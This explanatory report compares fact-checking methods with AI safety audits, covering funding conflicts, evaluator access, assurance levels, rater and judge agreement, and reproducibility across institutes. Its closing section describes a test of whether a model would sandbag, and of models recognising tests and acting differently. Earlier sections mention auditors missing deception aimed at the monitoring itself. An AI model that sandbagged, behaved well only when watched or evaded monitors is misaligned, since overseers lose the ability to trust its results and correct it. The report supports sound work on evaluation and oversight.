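When documents cannot settle a claim, fact-checkers ask experts, so a verdict can be wrong or out of date if the experts are. In 2020 PolitiFact rejected a doctor's claim that the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made and came from a laboratory, relying on scientists who thought nobody could have engineered it. Others later disputed that view more openly, and PolitiFact withdrew the check in 2021. *Narcissism of the Fact Checkers*, an article in Public, a newsletter hostile to fact-checkers, calls this the retraction of a "false debunking".

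That description goes too far, because withdrawing a verdict of "false" does not make the claim true. People also often confuse the question of whether the virus was engineered with the question of the outbreak's origin. A virus could escape from a laboratory without having been engineered, so evidence about engineering does not settle where the outbreak began.

PolitiFact's policy is to rate a statement on what people knew at the time, so new evidence alone would not have required a withdrawal. The withdrawal makes more sense if the experts had been too confident in 2020. An "unproven" rating, which PolitiFact lacks, would have suited the evidence better.

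A second organisation that consulted the same specialists would probably have reached the same verdict.

Auditors depend on experts when they decide which abilities would make an AI model dangerous. If specialists in biological weapons list the hardest steps in making one, and auditors test only for those steps, every auditor will miss a route that the specialists overlooked. An auditor can limit the damage by recording which experts it consulted, what they disagreed about, and what new evidence would require another test.

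### Dependence on platform money

A funder can influence which claims fact-checkers choose without interfering in any verdict. In 2021, Meta told its partners to concentrate on "provably false claims that are timely, trending and consequential", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Some Facts About Fact Checking*. Meta's programme also excluded politicians' own posts and advertisements. A fact-checker who followed these terms would rate few claims true and spend less time on politicians, who were the main subject of early fact-checking.

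Money from Meta was a large part of many organisations' income. In February 2026 IFCN surveyed its signatories about the previous year, and 141 organisations in 71 countries replied. In 2025, 56.2% took part in Meta's programme, down from 61.4% in 2024. Of the 85 that answered a question about how much they received, 37.7% got more than half of their revenue from Meta.

In the survey, Meta provided an average of 34.3% of organisations' revenue, down from 45.5% a year earlier. The averages for all revenue sources add up to about 128%, although each organisation's answers had to total 100%, possibly because each average leaves out organisations that skipped that source. If so, Meta's true share across the whole group would be lower.

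Meta closed only the American part of the programme, but fact-checkers in many countries had financial trouble in 2025. In the survey, 45.3% reported lower revenue, 38.3% had cut full-time staff, and only 22.6% described their finances as sustainable. Meta's decision contributed, as did the end of USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, which had funded journalism in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe.

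Most organisations survived. According to Ryan, the Duke Reporters' Lab counted 10 new projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped publishing. The worldwide total fell to 441 by the end of that year and to 437 by June 2026. The US total fell from 65 to 61 during 2025. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

The share of organisations that mostly checked political claims rose from 11% to 19%, while the share that mostly checked non-political online falsehoods fell from 31.4% to 24.1%. This shift is consistent with less platform money leading to less work on viral hoaxes, but the survey cannot establish the cause. The share of organisations covering each listed topic was lower than in 2024, with the steepest falls in historical claims (from 59.9% to 40.1%) and climate science (from 75.2% to 55.5%).

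A developer that pays for an audit can exert the same kind of influence through the contract. It might pay for tests of a model's hacking ability but not its ability to manipulate people, or exclude models that only its staff use. Even if every published result were accurate, readers would learn nothing about the risks the audit left out.

### Choosing claims by potential harm

Fact-checkers who cannot check everything need a defensible way to choose claims. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) describes a model that ranks false claims by the harm they could cause. Cunliffe-Jones developed it by studying 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading, and comparing those that led to harm with similar ones that did not. The harm must be objectively verifiable, such as illness, violence or damage to a business, so a brief emotional reaction does not count.

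The model has three questions:

- Would someone who believed the claim have a substantially false understanding of the facts?
- Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm?
- Do those people have the means and the motivation to act on it, either now or after hearing similar claims repeatedly?

How many believers count as "enough" depends on the harm. Many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story about child abuse at a Washington restaurant, but only one of them was needed to attack the restaurant. A damaging consumer boycott would need thousands of participants. The model also includes exceptions for claims that can do harm even if nobody believes them, such as a false headline that tempts people to click a link containing a computer virus.

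Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied the 2024 trial and reported that the model could help organisations focus on the most urgent claims. This work shows that the model is usable, but not yet that it is reliable or valid. Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that two more demanding tests remain. Reviewers need to examine whether different users apply the criteria consistently, and independent researchers need to compare the model's predictions with what actually happens.

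The model is also of limited practical use for selecting claims, because its first question is whether a claim is substantially false, and answering that requires evidence from the fact-check. A newsroom can guess the answer beforehand, but if it only checks claims it already suspects, it will publish few verdicts of "true". People with different politics may also disagree about which harms are most likely, so a written model does not remove the opportunity for bias.

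The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, is using the model to study the effects of AI-generated misinformation. Auditors could adapt the three questions to choose their tests, asking whether an AI system's answer would give someone a dangerous ability, how many people would need to use it, and whether they could act on it. These tests would concentrate on the worst outcomes, so an auditor who also wanted to report how often the system fails in ordinary use would need a separate random sample of requests.

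## What AI audit reports disclose

Much of the evidence behind an AI audit is confidential, so readers depend heavily on the report. They need to know what the auditor tested, how much the developer let the auditor see, and who paid for the work. Most reports omit at least some of this.

### What 20 reports contained

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025. To work out what a report should contain, they first read 25 papers on AI evaluation and interviewed ten experts, two of whom they left out of the final analysis. They turned the results into a template called an audit card, in which auditors justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and provide six kinds of context.

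The researchers gave each report 0 for context it omitted, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The table shows the averages.

| Kind of context | What the report should contain | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | The version tested, the risks considered, and what would make the results out of date | 1.25 |
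| Methodology | How the test worked and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Resource access | The auditors' access to the model, and their time and computing power | 0.35 |
| Process integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work and how to send corrections, plus a summary and definitions | 1.10 |

The 20 reports described the tests much better than the testing conditions. Twelve mentioned the auditors' expertise, but only 7 gave any information about their access and resources. Only 3 gave any information about process integrity, and these mostly described contracts with people hired to provide a human comparison, not with the auditors. None of the reports stated what would make its findings out of date.

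Only four reports disclosed whether anyone had reviewed them before publication, and only five offered the public a way to send feedback or corrections. The average for review is higher than one might expect from these counts, probably because the category also includes summaries and definitions, which are easier to supply.

Staufer and colleagues count a developer's tests of its own model as audits. Judging by the names in their results, 13 of the 20 reports came from developers. The other seven came from METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, and from the UK AI Security Institute, which worked with its American counterpart on two of them. The published scores average 0.98 for the outside reports and 0.80 for the developers' own. This difference is small, and the researchers chose the sample by hand.

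None of the seven outside reports received any points for process integrity. This is a serious omission because an outside evaluator's main advantage over the developer is independence, which readers can't assess without knowing who paid and on what terms.

The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. A report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could get full marks for review. The researchers didn't report how closely their scorers agreed, so we don't know whether a second team would have distinguished "minimal" from "comprehensive" in the same way. The finding that most reports left out payment and access altogether depends less on that distinction.

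Reporting also varied within a single company. The average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 across all the categories. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described public reporting as sparse and inconsistent. They noted that some system cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, so readers don't know whom to ask for details.

### How much developers let evaluators see

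Most outside evaluators have only public access to a model, according to Brundage and colleagues, who relied partly on their own experience because so little is published. The few who get private access often have only days and rarely more than a few weeks. Developers sometimes update a model during a test, or substitute a weaker version when their systems are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. A report that gives only the model's name may therefore not identify which version the evaluator tested.

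Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a common way to describe access. They consider three things separately: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They then combine these into three access levels:

- **AL1:** Evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers and written reasoning. They can also test versions without safety training and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The developer provides basic information, such as a list of safeguards and assertions about its own test results.
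- **AL2:** Evaluators can also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities behind its choice of words. The developer describes its internal testing methods in detail.
- **AL3:** Evaluators can examine and alter the model's internal workings. The developer shares full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

The levels are meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues match one level to each of the three standards the Code allows for: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This matching is their own interpretation, and they warn that using best-practice or state-of-the-art methods does not guarantee compliance.

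Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, so AL1 and AL2 include that minimum and AL3 allows longer. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 days. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading Anthropic model released in 2025, had about a week, which is less than even the lowest level provides.

Evaluators often call their access "black-box" if they can see only a model's outputs, "white-box" if they have full access to its internals, and "grey-box" if it is something in between. But Charnock and colleagues count reading a model's written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Like fact-checkers' labels, these terms help readers compare reports only if everyone defines them the same way. Until they do, an auditor should list exactly what the developer provided.

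Developers have several reasons to keep information confidential. Competitors could copy their methods for choosing training data, and an outsider could use the probabilities a model assigns to words to work out parts of its design. Criminals could exploit descriptions of successful attacks. Test transcripts may contain dangerous information about pathogens, and an auditor who works for several developers might pass know-how from one to another. Privacy law, trade secrets and export controls can also limit what a developer may share. Even when the information is safe to share, supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

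Companies in other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, and Charnock and colleagues think AI developers could do the same. They acknowledge that some newer technical tools for letting evaluators analyse a model without seeing confidential information are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

These reasons explain why an auditor might withhold a transcript, but not why so many reports omit basic facts about the audit. Disclosing that the developer paid the auditor, or that testing lasted five days, would not help anyone build a weapon or copy a model. An evaluation developer at an AI company gave Staufer and colleagues more ordinary reasons, including lack of time and a belief that technical details were enough to show an evaluation's quality. Brundage and colleagues likewise conclude that legitimate secrecy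 explains only part of what is missing.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define an audit more narrowly than Staufer's team does. They require an outside body to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. A system card is therefore evidence for auditors to examine, not an audit report. By this definition, full audits of the leading AI companies did not yet exist in January 2026, although Brundage and colleagues considered a few reviews close enough to count as early examples of the lowest level in their proposal.

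The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers can have in an auditor's conclusions.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, plus selected documents and interviews | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | One or more systems, test logs, decision records and staff across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
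| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and physical hardware, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1, auditors largely trust what the company tells them. They would typically conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check whether staff followed the stated rules before releasing a model. Only AAL-4 auditors assume that the company may be trying hard to deceive them.

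The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable models and calls for the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. It estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. As of January 2026, the paper's estimate was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

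Unlike a fact-checker's rating, an assurance level measures only how thoroughly the auditor looked. PolitiFact's False rating combines thoroughness with findings, because it can cover unsupported claims as well as disproved ones. If an audit report gave both a verdict and an assurance level, readers could tell whether a claim had held up under months of investigation or a few weeks of testing.

The levels were presented as preliminary sketches and still need testing. Two auditors might disagree about whether an audit with broad access to documents but little time belongs at AAL-1 or AAL-2.

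Developers would also have to make claims that an auditor can check. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators mostly measure what models do and seldom verify developers' claims, partly because the claims are too vague. An auditor can hardly verify that safeguards are "effective", but could check a claim that they block a named type of attack at a stated rate.

An appendix to the proposal looks for lessons in six other fields: food safety, consumer product safety, safety-critical engineering, aviation, penetration testing (in which hired experts try to break into a computer system) and financial auditing. Journalism isn't among them, but some of the proposal's recommendations resemble fact-checkers' rules, such as documenting the work well enough for someone else to repeat it and letting the company respond before publication.

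Brundage and colleagues also want independent watchdogs to measure whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Fact-checkers' codes don't require either of these checks.

### Who pays the auditor

Philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for outside assessment. When a company pays for its own audit, the auditor may fear losing the next contract if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues' main cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen could have lost a lot of income by upsetting its client.

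An AI developer that hires an auditor is paying for a judgement on itself. Meta's payments to fact-checkers created a milder conflict of interest, because Meta was mainly paying them to check other people's posts.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result. This rule is not enough, they argue, because the auditor may still hope for more work. They also want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company and audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below that level, because so few companies build the most capable models.

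At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The proposal lists insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy as possible sources of payment. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate results, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but some have begun excluding harm caused by AI from their policies. The proposal reports little evidence on how well these alternatives work and does not choose one. It calls for progress towards a new payment model by the end of 2026.

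An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still depends on the developer for permission to test the next model before release, and may soften criticism to keep that access. A conflict-of-interest statement should therefore cover access and publication rights as well as money.

### What evaluators are asked to disclose

Developers, governments and evaluators have issued new guidance on reporting. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that each report identify the kind of claim it supports. The claim may be about the most a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models, and each kind needs a different test setup. For example, testing models under identical conditions is best for comparing them, but it may miss an ability that a model shows only with better tools.

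OpenAI also wants evaluators to report the model's settings, tools and safeguards, and the time, money and number of attempts they allowed. If a model was still improving when the budget ran out, the report should present the score as a lower bound. Evaluators should disclose how they looked for misleading results. In one METR test, for example, a model seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded successes that relied on shortcuts.

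The playbook is useful on test setups, but it comes from OpenAI, a company whose own models are evaluated. It doesn't recommend that evaluators disclose who paid them or what the developer stopped them from publishing, and all its recommendations are subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its coding tool. This may reveal abilities that a simpler setup would miss, but evaluators should disclose which parts of the setup the developer chose.

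The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AAIMES Network), whose members are nine countries and the EU, has begun publishing shared guidance. Canada's contribution, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system tested, the limits on interpreting the results, and any potential conflicts of interest. It also recommends that they report how far people checked any automated scoring.

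The Canadian guidance recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. The interval does not account for problems with the test's validity.

The guidance also says evaluators should not publish dangerous test content or instructions for defeating safeguards. They should withhold some test questions too, because developers might train later models on them and make the scores meaningless. Governments and other trusted bodies could receive more detail than the public. Evaluators can still describe how they created and validated the material they keep secret.

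AAIMES Network's *Best Practice* is a guide to running automated tests, often with an LLM judge, and leaves red-teaming and the interpretation of results to other documents. It advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and to record every change while refining a test. Publishing the results of that comparison would give readers something close to an inter-rater agreement figure.

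Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluation organisations founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the results. It also covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication.

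The table compares four of these documents on five kinds of disclosure that matter in fact-checking. A "yes" means that the document recommends the disclosure, not that evaluators make it.

| | Staufer and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | OpenAI | AAIMES Network, Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Defined verdicts | No scale, but guidance on interpreting scores | No scale, but four assurance levels | No scale, but three types of claim | No |
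| Rater agreement figures | No, but an account of how reviewers settled disagreements | Yes, as a measure of audit quality across the field | No | No, but the extent of human checks on automated scores |
| Right of reply | No, but a feedback channel | Yes | No | No |
| Correction log | No, but a way to submit new information | Findings lose their status when conditions change | No | No |

Fact-checkers' codes are stricter about replies and corrections than most of this guidance. But a right of reply needs more care in an audit, because developers already have influence over the work. Brundage and colleagues would let the company respond only at set points and would include its objections in the final record where appropriate, so that readers could see how the auditor dealt with them.

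Failing to define verdicts is harder to excuse. An auditor could disclose every setting and conflict of interest and still conclude that a system is "low risk", a phrase another auditor might use for a different level of danger.

### Voluntary rules and legal duties

Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance documents, including laws, international statements and company policies, to see whether they required or recommended each kind of disclosure. Only eight covered process integrity. Only two covered auditors' access and resources, and neither was among the six company policies. South Korea's AI law, which was due to take effect in January 2026, scored zero in every category.

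Even the count of eight may be too high, because it includes the EU. The draft EU Code that the researchers read appeared to require checks for conflicts of interest among outside evaluators, but it did not require developers to include the results in the Model Report they submit to the EU's AI Office.

The Code is the closest of these rules to a legal duty to allow outside evaluation. Signing is voluntary, but signatories that comply are presumed to meet the relevant requirements of the EU's binding AI Act. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that signatories must arrange independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, and that Meta and Chinese developers had not signed. The AAIMES Network points out that tests under the Code must also be valid and reproducible.

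Elsewhere, outside assessment was largely voluntary at the start of 2026. Brundage and colleagues reported that regulations generally required companies only to have safety and security policies, which in some places did not need to be detailed. An auditor can check whether a company follows its policy, but a vague policy makes the audit easier to pass.

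## Whether AI safety tests give the same result twice

Even an audit report that discloses every setting and payment can contain a result that a second team would not get. Two teams testing the same model for harmful answers might disagree because their raters have different standards, the model gave them different answers, they set up their tests differently, or the developer changed the model between tests. Fact-checkers also disagree about standards and methods, but the statement they check, such as a minister's sentence about crime, stays the same.

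### How often people agree that an answer is harmful

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled 1,050 AI models' answers as harmful or harmless. They agreed on 92.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.66. Hired fact-checkers had kappa values of about 0.4, but they had more categories to choose from and had to do their own research.

The first person marked 161 answers as harmful and the second marked 103. These totals imply that both marked the same 93 answers, the first marked another 68, and the second marked another 10. So they agreed on only 54% of the answers that either of them thought harmful. An auditor who hired only the first person would have reported a harm rate of 15.3%, compared with 9.8% for one who hired only the second. More careful reading might not close that gap, because the two people seem to have used different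 thresholds for harm.

People agree more when the question is narrower. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people read 185 answers to harmful requests without knowing which model had written them. In all but two cases, they agreed on whether the model had refused (kappa = 0.95). But a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing and still give no useful help. An auditor who counted only refusals would therefore get very consistent results that could overstate how often the model gives harmful help.

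Agreement can also vary with the model being tested. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated answers from four models on a five-point harmfulness scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 overall, but it ranged from 0.53 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Claude refused more often than the other models, so its ratings probably varied less, which can lower alpha just as rare categories lower kappa. Combining very harmful answers from one model with polite refusals from another also inflates the overall figure, so a reader interested in one model needs the agreement figure for that model.

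### Disagreement that more care would not remove

*DisaBench* (2026), a test for answers that harm disabled people, had the lowest agreement here. Raters labeled 525 pairs of prompts and answers "harmful" or "safe". Their kappas averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72, and they disagreed on 27% of the pairs. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and close to chance for answers that expressed pity (0.09).

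Each of the four raters gave the highest harm ratings to prompts in categories that matched their own experience of disability. Four people are too few to separate the effects of experience and personality, but earlier research cited in *DisaBench* also found that people close to a group see harms against it as more severe. Someone who has often been pitied may notice condescension in a sentence that another rater finds kind, without either of them misreading it.

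Careful raters can also disagree because laws differ between countries. In a multilingual test by government AI institutes, Canadian raters assessed answers in Cantonese. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt did not test what its designers intended. A rater applying the law of a country where the poem was still protected could have judged the same answer the opposite way.

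A majority vote treats the minority's labels as errors. That makes sense if the question is whether a chemical procedure would work, but less sense if the minority are the people an answer is likely to hurt. Auditors could keep every rater's label and report results by raters' relevant background, then use adjudication only for questions that evidence can settle.

### Language models as judges

People cannot read every answer in a large test, so auditors often use an LLM judge. The judge in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness* had a kappa of 0.83 with the first person and 0.67 with the second. It agreed with the first person more than the two people agreed with each other, which shows that it used roughly the first person's standard. If the second person's standard was right, the judge marked about 60 answers too many.

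Judges, like people, do better on narrow questions. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, two judges reached kappas of 0.92 and 0.95 against the final human labels for refusal, but only 0.78 and 0.76 for whether an answer had complied unsafely. Most errors on unsafe compliance were false alarms. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters ranged from 0.71 on harmful instructions to 0.56 on ambiguous prompts.

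Judges can disagree substantially. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three models built to detect unsafe content, and their pairwise kappas were 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. One of them, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others, but more about chemical and radiological weapons. An auditor's choice of judge could therefore affect which danger looks most serious.

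Results also depend on the language of the test. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five LLM judges on five kinds of task in 25 languages. The judges' consistency across languages, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged only about 0.3. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by a fact-checking platform, offers the closest comparison with fact-checkers. Five leading AI models, all able to search the web, rated 997 claims from the platform's users on a five-point scale from True to False. All five gave the same rating for 37% of the claims. Pairs of models agreed on 49% to 76%, a range that includes the 64% agreement Lim found between PolitiFact and The Washington Post.

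The pattern of disagreement was also similar. When most of the models chose True or False, all five agreed about half the time, but they rarely all agreed on a middle rating. Google's model used Mostly True for 7% of claims and Perplexity's used it for 28%. Only 3% of claims received both a True and a False. Alpha, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.77. Lenz had no answer key, so the study measures the models' consistency and not their accuracy.

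### Errors that judges share

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of harmful answers. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4% of them, and an auditor can find most of the errors by checking the answers the judges disagree on. If both judges miss the same answers, comparing them will not reveal the errors.

Two AI judges could make the same errors if they learned from the same material. Two developers may train their models on much of the same web text, buy labels from people following similar instructions, or use one model's outputs to train another. If answers that open with a warning are usually harmless in that material, both judges may learn to treat a warning as a sign of safety.

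LLM judges do make that mistake. In the multilingual exercise, the most common reason for a judge to disagree with a person was that an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The judge often rated such answers acceptable. Vij and colleagues used only one judge, so we can't tell from their result whether shared training was the cause. They did choose a judge from a different model family than the models it graded, in case it favoured related models. A second judge is most useful if it has different weaknesses, which an auditor can find out only by comparing both judges' ratings with people's.

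### How the grading instructions matter

In a later exercise, two judges assessed whether agents had behaved safely in tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

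Some disagreements were about what counted as a failure. When an agent began a malicious task but stopped to ask a question, people failed it for going partway, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. The judges' first instructions listed only ways to fail, which sometimes led them to mark successful outcomes as failures. The institutes rewrote the instructions to define both passing and failing, but did not measure how much the change improved agreement.

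The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea used more specific instructions in 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how they broke each task into 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions. For example, the judge checked whether an email contained any API keys, which are passwords for software, instead of whether it contained "sensitive information". People agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the questions they reviewed in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

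The wording probably helped, but the tasks and judges also differed, so we can't tell how much. These percentages also aren't corrected for chance, which matters because agents met most of the criteria. Narrow questions make a test less valid, since a judge told to look for API keys might overlook a leaked home address.

Even specific questions left room for interpretation. One agent had to summarise reports and remove private details, but it read only the titles, so it never saw those details. The judge marked its handling of the data as safe. The human reviewer thought the criterion did not apply, because the agent never had a chance to leak anything.

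### What happens when institutes repeat a test

The AAIMES Network of government institutes has run several joint exercises to find out why test results differ. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on public sets of questions. The tests measured ability, not safety, but the problems they exposed could also affect safety tests.

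On school mathematics problems, Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9%, while Britain's scored it at 94.8% and the United States' at 96.4%. The three teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

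On a reading test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in America's. The British and American scores differed by 9.4 points, though each had a margin of error of less than half a point. Each margin covered only variation within one institute's test, not differences in how the institutes ran the test.

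The Singapore–Korea exercise was closer to a repeat of a safety test. Both institutes used the same 12 scenarios, three agents, judge and criteria, and ran each scenario ten times with each agent. The tasks were ordinary office work, such as handling refunds or preparing handover files, in which an agent might reveal private data by mistake.

But each institute built its own testing software. Singapore used imitation or locally installed tools, while some of Korea's were live services. Singapore's simulated user took turns talking with the agent, whereas Korea's agent had to use a tool to contact the user. The institutes also set different limits on how long a run could last. The table shows the share of runs that met every criterion for doing the task correctly and handling data safely.

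| Scenarios designed by | Agent | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs of results are within five percentage points of each other. The exception is Agent B on Singapore's scenarios, where the results differ by 23 points. With 60 runs at each institute, a gap that large would be unusual by chance. It came from how well the agent completed the tasks. Singapore found that the agent met all the safety criteria in 100% of those runs, and Korea found 98.3%. An auditor would therefore have reached much the same verdict at either institute on whether Agent B handles data safely in these scenarios, but not on whether it completes the tasks.

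The rule for unfinished runs also affected the results. Singapore left out 17 runs of the Korean scenarios because they had reached the limit. If it had counted them as failures, its figures for those scenarios would have been 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, all within two percentage points of Korea's. Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce on independently built software, even when institutes try to align their tests.

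### Telling the sources of variation apart

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it generates text partly at random. In the agent exercise described by Seah and colleagues, two models attempted each of 79 cybersecurity puzzles ten times. One model solved 49% of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and for the other model the figure was 57%. If two institutes had each tested a model only once on each puzzle, they could easily have disagreed about which puzzles it could solve.

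If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, two independent attempts will give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for a task the model solves half the time. A few attempts may also miss rare harms altogether. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 5% of the time, ten independent attempts will produce at least one harmful answer only about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

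According to the AAIMES Network, outputs vary even when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. Providers may also run the same model in different ways, such as with lower numerical precision, which can change its abilities. In the cybersecurity tests, repeated attempts reduced the uncertainty, but most of the reduction came from the first five.

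An auditor can't always predict which parts of the test setup will matter. In those tests, changing the agents' instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature worsened one model's results but not the other's. Success rates levelled off before the models had used a million tokens (the word fragments they read and write). But in another set of cybersecurity tests, cited by OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute raised the token limit from 10 million to 100 million, and performance improved by up to 59% with no sign of levelling off.

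Updating a model can make its safety test results better or worse. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts to four models and later to their successors. The newer GPT and Claude models gave harmful answers more often than the older ones, while the newer Pixtral model did so less often. The size of the changes is unclear, because the paper gives the overall rise for GPT as 8% but reports rates that rose from 4–7% to 26–27%.

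The raters had also changed, from a group of 17 to a group of 12. Ford and colleagues adjusted for each rater's severity, but having the second group re-rate some of the older models' answers would have been a more direct check. METR did something similar after expanding its tests and moving to new software, retesting models under the new setup to make old and new scores comparable.

The next table shows how an auditor could identify each source of variation and whether having a second person rate the same answers would help.

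| Source of variation | How to detect it | How to reduce it | Does a second rating help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Have different people rate the same answers | Clearer definitions, more raters, adjudication | Yes |
| Random outputs | Run the same test again with nothing changed | More attempts at each task | No |
| Test setup | Have another team build and run the test | Shared code, or results from several setups | Only if a rater notices a fault in the records |
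| Model updates | Give the old test to the new version | Test a fixed version, and retest after updates | No |

Having several people review the same material, as fact-checkers do, therefore helps with only one of these problems. The practice is still worth borrowing, because an auditor who has not measured how much raters disagree may mistake a change of raters for a change in the model. But if an auditor can collect only 1,000 ratings and the raters already agree closely, rating 1,000 different answers once each will usually reveal more about the model than rating 500 answers twice.

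### When a model recognises the test

A politician's statement stays the same whether or not anyone checks it, but an AI model may detect signs of a test and behave differently. This would be like a politician who spoke accurately only when fact-checkers were in the room. The fact-checkers could judge all of those speeches correctly and still misjudge how accurate the politician was elsewhere.

Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would hide its abilities if it had reason to think that a high score might lead to the removal of some of its knowledge or prevent its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, so there was little sign that it did. But its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples.

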